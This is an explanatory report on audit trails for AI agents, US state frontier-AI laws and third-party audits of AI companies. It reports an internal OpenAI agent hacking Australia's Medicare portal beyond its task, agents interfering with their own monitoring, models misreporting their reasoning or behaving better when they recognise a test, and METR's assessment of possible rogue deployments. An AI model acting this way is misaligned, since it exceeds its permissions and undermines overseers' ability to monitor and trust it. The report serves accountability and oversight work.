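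Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things for each action: what the agent proposed, which rules the system applied, whether a human approved, what actually ran, what changed as a result, which information the agent had used, which software version it ran on, and who had delegated the task. The distinction between approval and result matters because the two can differ. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a spacecraft operator who clicks "Reject" while the software sends the command anyway. The log correctly records the refusal, but a reader who saw only that entry would conclude that the human was in control.

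Agents can also lose information in long conversations, because the surrounding software often replaces the older parts with a summary. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these summaries kept an average of 17% of the limits users had set. A customer might mention early on that she retires in five years and later receive advice that doesn't take this into account. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the log to list what each summary kept and dropped. They inserted faults into 240 agent runs and found that records of this kind helped locate the causes and revealed violations that did not appear in ordinary tool logs.

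Proposals differ on whether to log an agent's reasoning, the text that many models write before acting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log it, including the plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private or confidential material, and some providers forbid customers from storing it. The reasoning could give investigators useful leads, but it is poor evidence on its own because a model may misreport why it acted.

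Agents have interfered with their own monitoring, so they should not have access to the audit record. In Shah and Kathrotia's approach, the surrounding software rather than the model writes each entry, and the log is kept in a store that the agent cannot modify. An agent can still act without leaving an entry if it finds a route that the software does not monitor.

### Speed and storage

Ojewale and colleagues say that their program needs little extra work to install, but they did not measure its speed. They leave to future research how auditors use audit trails and whether people behave differently when they know one exists.

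Results from similar systems suggest that audit trails add little computing overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, mostly on artificial data. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. This was 93 times slower than adding entries to an unprotected list, but recording an event still took far less time than a model takes to write an answer. Nian and colleagues report that a system that also checks each action against safety rules before allowing it added 8.3 milliseconds.

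A system that logs ten million events a day, at 512 bytes each, would need about 5 gigabytes of storage a day, or 1.9 terabytes a year. A large bank could easily afford that much storage. Full conversations and documents would take more space, and they create most of the legal difficulties.

### Personal data and trade secrets

A conversation about a mortgage may reveal a customer's income, divorce or illness. Under the proposal, the trail contains only hashes and redacted summaries, with links to full logs that fewer people may open. But hashes alone do not always hide the content. A century has fewer than 40,000 possible birth dates, so anyone could hash each one and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest hashing identifiers with a secret key, which prevents anyone without the key from doing this.

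Customers may also have a right to have their data deleted, but removing a record breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* solves the technical problem by deleting the encrypted text and keeping the hash, so an auditor can still verify that a decision took place and what it was. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a related method and warn that it may not satisfy European privacy law, partly because the remaining data could still be linked to a person.

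Deletion is harder when agents have long-term memory. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the conversation behind each memory for as long as the memory exists, so that its source can be traced. A bank whose assistant remembers customers for ten years would then also hold some of their conversations for ten years. The trail also contains employees' decisions, and Ojewale and colleagues warn against using it to justify surveillance of workers. They recommend logging who reads the trail.

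Trade secrets are a problem mainly between companies. The bank did not build the underlying model, and the supplier may refuse to share its records. Under the proposal, the supplier could publish a signed reference with version numbers and hashes. If it later hands over a test report, the bank can check that this is the same report referenced in February. The bank cannot judge the quality of the tests until it reads the report. For disputes, Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a more selective compromise in which each event has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys.

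### Finding the mistake in a complete record

A busy system can produce millions of records, and an investigator has to find the few that matter. Labelled fields make simple questions easier to answer. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched an ordinary log by keyword for the relevant safety check and got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search by field returned only the correct one. They wrote the questions themselves, so searches may work less well in real investigations.

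Working out where a long chain of actions went wrong is much harder. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls tracing such runs by hand prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. AI can help, but not reliably. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Opus 5 logs of failed runs involving several agents and asked which step first caused the failure. It named the right step in 46% of cases from the raw log, and in 55% when it first turned the log into a diagram of how each step influenced later ones. On a harder set of runs, the diagram method was right in 29% of cases.

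Newer models may do better, and part of the difficulty is that the question assumes a single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that some researchers argue a failure often has no such step. On the easier set, Opus 5 came within three steps of the labelled mistake 84% of the time. That is accurate enough for an investigator to know where to start reading, but not to decide whether the bank should blame the engineer, the committee or the supplier.

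## American laws and pledges on frontier AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring frontier AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report the most serious incidents to the state. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. Congress has not passed a comparable law, but six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

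California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, when Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with a nearly verbatim copy of California's text. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators then restored some stronger measures in negotiations. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three laws use the same core template.

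### Who has to comply

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York first defined large developers by computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a 2026 amendment switched to revenue, which narrowed the group.

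Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and report critical incidents to the state. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments, and only they face fines for breaking these rules. A start-up with revenue of $300 million that trained a frontier model would have to report a critical incident, but it would not face a fine under any of the three laws if it failed to do so.

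### What they publish before a launch

The safety framework explains how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. It covers only catastrophic risk. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. None of the three acts covers discrimination in hiring or benefits, the subject of most earlier accountability laws.

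When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A model card can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

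Developers may publish the report on launch day, so no outsider has to see it beforehand. Canada's Directive is stricter here because it requires peer review before launch for systems above the lowest level.

A model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report, because the laws define deployment as making a model available to others. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require officials to agree to the change.

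All three states can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague. A developer can change an inconvenient promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

The laws differ mainly in what happens after launch. The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

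| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
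| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Section on whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York |
| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must notify an authority that can respond, such as the police. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through freedom of information requests and will see only anonymised totals in the yearly summaries.

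The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2% of that for a first violation, whereas the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of revenue for breaches of its high-risk rules.

### The Medicare breach as a test

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

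The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

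OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless criticised the company's response. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better.

Only California's law was in force at the time, but the three laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", so one comparison applies to all three. The definition covers four kinds of event.

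| Reportable event | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured | No. The agent entered a government server, and the model's weights were not the target |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. A cyberattack without human oversight is the right type of event, but the known damage is nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
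| The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | No. There are no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Not on the public account, which describes an attack on Australia's server and no deception of OpenAI |

So probably none of the three laws would have required a report, and the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made no difference. New York's law might not have applied at all, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and OpenAI may have run this internal agent elsewhere.

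The California, New York and Illinois laws would have required a report if the agent's logs contained evidence that it had hidden its actions from OpenAI's monitors in a way that revealed a greater catastrophic risk. The laws exempt tests designed to provoke such deception, but the agent's task, which concerned medical spending, was not such a test. If OpenAI had recognised such an incident on 12 August, the report would have been due by 15 August in New York and Illinois and by 27 August in California. OpenAI wrote to Australia on 10 September, two weeks after California's deadline.

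None of the deadlines covers the 54 days between the breach and 12 August, because they start when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A company that rarely checks its agents' logs can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet a 72-hour deadline.

A report to California might not have reached Australia either. The state may forward reports to its own legislature and agencies and to the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include Australia, but is not required to.

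A high threshold is practical because agents misbehave in small ways all the time during training, and a state office with a few staff could not read a report on each case. But entering another government's computer without permission is more serious. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside system would have covered the Medicare breach without requiring reports of failed tests.

New York could introduce such a duty most easily, because its new office within the Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several definitions every year, including that of a frontier model, but those definitions do not include "critical safety incident".

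### Employees who report a danger

California and Illinois bar frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities or their superiors of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the Medicare breach in a log would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

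Large developers must also give these safety employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and tell its officers and directors about the reports at least every three months, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. Such a channel might have allowed Sandra Palmen's memo to bypass her superiors.

California's whistleblower protection is easier to use in court than Illinois's. Once an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. It may also have to pay the employee's legal fees. The Illinois act has neither rule. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, which is a serious omission because staff may be the only people who know that a company has failed to report something.

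### What the Illinois auditor has to examine

A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in American law.

The auditor checks whether the company complied with the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements about risk. The signed report must contain:

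- whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power
- the methods used and the kinds of information examined
- the names of the people who took part, their conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages such conflicts

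The audit does not directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section. An auditor can still examine it indirectly, because the company must follow its framework, and the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents. For example, a careful auditor might ask why OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare breach.

The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework and does not have to decide whether the model is safe. If the framework sets a dangerously high threshold for concern and the company observes it, the auditor should report compliance. An audit can therefore reveal broken promises, but a company that promised very little will pass easily.

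For an auditor to count as independent in Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. The act does not define "financial interest", and it is unclear whether a firm that earns most of its income from consulting for a developer could also audit that developer.

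The law lets the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These rules protect secrets but make it harder for the auditor to check a doubtful passage later.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General are entitled only to the redacted copy, so unless they obtain an unredacted one by other means, they will have to trust the company's judgement about what to redact. Legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain an unredacted copy, because the act exempts any in their possession from public disclosure.

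### The White House accord

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no dates. They agreed on dates in December with the administration's AI task force, whose chair is the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

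- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audit. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December, schedule the work for 2028 and still meet the deadline. None of the dated commitments requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

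Even so, the accord may have some effect. Six competitors have made the same promise for the same date, so a journalist can ask each of them in January to name its auditor. The accord also comes a year before Illinois starts to require audits. Companies that begin early will learn which records they lack in time to start keeping them, and auditors will gain experience on models that few outsiders have examined. The board committee could also help if it hears from the auditor directly.

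### Bills that would require audits

The most important proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that the company supported parts of it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal audit requirement. OpenAI could still oppose other parts of the bill, so it matters whether the company accepts the rules on access and publication as well as the principle of independent audits.

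California nearly required audits before Illinois did. An earlier version of SB 53 called for annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the audits would not have started until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law omits the audit requirement. Route Fifty attributes significant changes in the bill to pressure from AI developers, though it does not single out the audit clause.

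States have since turned their attention to auditors. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures enacted in 2026. SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for organisations that verify AI companies' claims, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and bars anyone not listed in it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. None of these measures requires developers to be audited.

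The Illinois act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards, but no public body checks their competence in advance. A California registry could solve this problem by giving Illinois developers a list of qualified auditors, but only if California rejects unqualified applicants. Otherwise, registration could make weak auditors seem more credible than they are.

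### Is disclosure enough?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a first step. Because AI changes so quickly, governments risk entrenching the wrong safeguards if they make rules too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait too long. The companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

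This argument is persuasive only if disclosure produces the evidence that lawmakers need. The report cites models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases as proof that earlier fears have become real. Yet the Medicare breach, an incident of this kind, would probably not have entered California's incident statistics. Ziosi et al. recognise part of the problem and call on California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The law also gives the state few means to verify what companies disclose. It creates no right to inspect a laboratory or test a model, so officials depend on whistleblowers and on contradictions in the published documents.

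Supporters of mandatory audits want an outside party to check what developers report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputation on a client's figures. It points to Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud was exposed. Andersen's collapse probably made other auditors more careful, but concern for its own reputation had not stopped Andersen from approving a paying client's false accounts.

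Accountants also have an agreed way to count money, while experts on AI disagree about which risks matter most. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more varied expertise, but warns that it is notoriously hard to build tests that measure what the assessor wants to know. These difficulties affect audits of a model's safety more than the Illinois audit, which mostly checks whether a company did what it wrote down. For example, an auditor can establish that a promised test never took place without knowing how to design a perfect one.

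### Should federal rules replace state laws?

A company that sells one model across the country would prefer to follow one set of rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) calls the state laws an "emerging patchwork". President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to override them, but New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, Axios, 2025). Another advantage of federal rules is that Washington has intelligence agencies and contacts with foreign governments, so a federal office would have been better placed than a Californian one to warn Australia.

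Complying with three state laws is less of a burden for frontier developers than it may seem, because the states copied one another's definitions. A company that reports every critical incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, and one safety framework can satisfy all three laws. The main additional burden is the audit required by Illinois, the strictest of the three states, so companies that object to the patchwork of state laws may mainly be objecting to the Illinois law.

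The states argue that they acted because Congress did not. According to the Daily Herald, Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed the Illinois act that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, and he blamed special interests for their failure to do so. The states do not oppose uniform rules in general. California's law overrides recent city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and Illinois reserves regulation of these models to the state.

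The state laws also allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. California and New York can accept a federal incident report in place of their own if the federal standard is at least as strict, although New York still requires a copy. Illinois would let a federal standard replace its act more broadly, but only if that standard also requires comparable independent audits. These provisions would spare companies duplicate work without lowering the standard. But Congress could override the state laws without meeting these conditions, and a federal law that required only disclosure could end the Illinois audits before the first one begins.

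## Third-party audits of frontier AI companies

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI company, outsiders examine the company using non-public information. Illinois will require such audits every year from 2028, and Stan reports that six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Neither the law nor the promise specifies how much time and access an auditor needs to reach a credible conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) addresses this question by proposing four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

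Nearly fifty people contributed to the proposal. Some work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of this work and stand to benefit from more of it.

### What counts as an audit

Under the proposal, an auditor uses deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The auditor also evaluates the company's systems and practices against laws, good industry practice and the company's own policies. A researcher who assesses a public chatbot without this access and publishes the results has not conducted an audit.

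Brundage and colleagues insist on this access because public information omits too much. A developer may use its most capable model only internally, and it has good reasons not to publish how someone might use a model to build a weapon.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI do not cover the fourth kind. The proposal leaves out broader changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, because it focuses on harm that an auditor can link to one company's conduct.

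### Why audit the company as well as the model

An auditor can test one system correctly and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that someone treats a part as if it represented the whole. They describe four kinds:

- Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one.
- Configuration drift: the company changes the instructions, filters or tools around a model, so the test result no longer describes the system in use.
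- Unsafe combinations of safe parts: a model refuses a harmful request in a single chat but contributes to the same harm when software links many smaller steps together.
- Boundary mismatch: the company protects its public product well but its model weights poorly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards.

The table illustrates portfolio blindness with invented numbers. A developer uses the same model in three systems. An auditor spends three weeks on one of them, the public chatbot, and sends it 400 requests for help breaking into computers. The other rows show what the same requests would have produced in the other two systems.

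| System | Safeguards | Requests it helped with | In the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Filters and monitoring | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | Yes |
| Version for a security firm | Looser filters | 60 of 400 (15%) | No |
| Internal coding agent | No filters, and access to the internet | 180 of 400 (45%) | No |

The auditor correctly reports that the chatbot helped in 0.5% of cases. An insurer that applied this figure to the whole company would be badly wrong, because the internal agent helped 90 times as often.

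The auditor first has to find the other two systems, which more thorough testing of the chatbot would not reveal. One way to find them is to account for how the company uses its computing power. If the chatbot and the security firm's version use 70% of it, the auditor can ask what the other 30% is for.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions, all together. This is much more work than testing a model. They accept that a single audit may focus on one part, provided the report states what the auditor assumed about the rest.

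### Four assurance levels

The proposal's levels, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), depend partly on how much of a model the auditor can inspect. With black-box access, an auditor can send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access exposes some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access exposes all of them.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasible in January 2026? | Rough cost |
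|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with the option of switching off filters, and some internal documents about the system | Tests for dangerous abilities, short attacks on the safeguards, interviews with key staff | Yes | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems, records of computing power, incidents and decisions, and staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, confirming that the tested model is the one in use, comparing decisions with policy | Not yet, but expected by mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
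| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, the training data, and any process, decision or relevant employee | Constant automated monitoring, reviews of major decisions as the company makes them | No, perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus logs that reveal tampering, and physical sites | Several separate teams, unannounced inspections, checks for altered hardware, rewards for whistleblowers | No, perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

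The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. This audit could find that a model writes working attack code, but probably not that staff ignore a written policy. An AAL-2 audit can expose carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but the auditor still has to assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the parts they examine resemble the rest.

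AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for auditing a company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it with the checks used in arms control and think an AI safety agreement between the United States and China may one day require it.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and think the most advanced developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They say the costs are very uncertain, but several million dollars a year is affordable for a company with revenue above $500 million, the threshold in the American state laws.

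A weak audit could do harm by making people trust a company too much. Brundage and colleagues admit that an AAL-1 examination would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They propose that each report state its level, so that readers know what the auditor could not rule out. This should help insurers and regulators, who have reason to read the details. It will help the public less, because a company can announce that it "passed an audit" without mentioning the level. Many people similarly believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors do not undertake to show that.

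### How long a finding lasts

An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as safety culture and the rules for approving a launch, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the settings of running systems and raise an alarm when they differed from those the auditor had approved.

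Each certificate would also name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filters. A material change to any of these would automatically downgrade the certificate until the auditor had reviewed the system again. The weak point is that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI model's abilities should count as material, whereas accountants have established ways to decide whether an error in a company's accounts is material. A strict rule would keep auditors constantly reviewing trivial updates, but companies could describe almost any update as trivial if the rule were loose.

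### What companies have promised

An auditor also needs a standard to judge against, and for now that is often the company's own safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasons for each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, so a company that disagrees can identify the exact entry it disputes.

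| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median overall score | 18% |
| Lowest overall score (Cohere) | 8% |
| A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion | 54% |
| Median for risk governance | 20% |
| Median for having an executive in charge of risk | 0% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. An outside auditor at one of those seven would probably have to do much of the basic checking that internal auditors do elsewhere.

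The scores are low partly because they compare AI companies with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The 54% is a fairer comparison because it includes only commitments that at least one AI company has already made. The scores also measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

Vague wording is a more serious problem for auditors than missing commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. If the wording is that a company "may consider" a pause, an auditor cannot find the company in breach, whether or not it pauses.

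Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) lists three versions of its policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, so its December score applies to an older version. An auditor reviewing a whole year has to check each decision against the version in force at the time.

### Reviews completed in 2026

METR carried out the main published reviews of 2026. It began in 2025 with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits.

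In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR received an unredacted copy and other internal material. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible" but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR was more confident that the risk was low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

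Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but newer models no longer mention in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, so an auditor is less likely to notice it.

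METR's second review of the year concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. A model able to do AI research by itself is a concern because it could speed up progress beyond anyone's control. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it even if they believed the chance was 40%.

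Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic was expected to correct the report. An outsider with only the published text could hardly have found this mistake, so it is good evidence that access is valuable.

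METR (2026) judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR began this review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, months after the model's release, so the findings came too late to affect the launch.

Each of these reviews examined one company's argument about one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to what Brundage and colleagues want, because it assessed how companies use AI internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how the companies monitored them. METR assessed whether a "rogue deployment" could occur, in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission.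 It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it hard to shut down.

METR acknowledges that any company in this pilot could withdraw without METR announcing it until the company had approved the use of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

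The deepest access was announced in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team had six members and Anthropic could not veto what they published. Three weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

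None of these reviews clearly reached AAL-2. The October assessment involved deep access but covered only one area of risk, whereas an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's practices more broadly and take months.

They were also voluntary. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises only to "work towards" comprehensive external review of its risk reports. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for such a review, but it had not done so for the August report when thezvi (2026) discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

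### Secrets and redactions

Deep access is risky for the company. An auditor who can examine model weights or security plans could leak them, and one who works for several rivals could accidentally pass ideas between them. Brundage and colleagues borrow precautions from other fields. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on computers it supplies and monitors, and different auditors could each see part of the secret material. In mergers, "clean teams" already study confidential documents but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage.

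Technical methods might eventually reduce the need for trust. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders could get reliable evidence without unrestricted access to a model's weights. One approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of secure computing for joint evaluations by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but it used only small systems not in commercial use.

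Such precautions protect secrets during an audit, but the company may also want to keep those secrets out of the published report. In the spring review of automated research, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication, but it did neither. By autumn it had given up the veto but kept the right to redact, which it used heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster.

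This may well be true, and METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Under Anthropic's plan, the company may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but readers cannot tell whether it has followed this rule.

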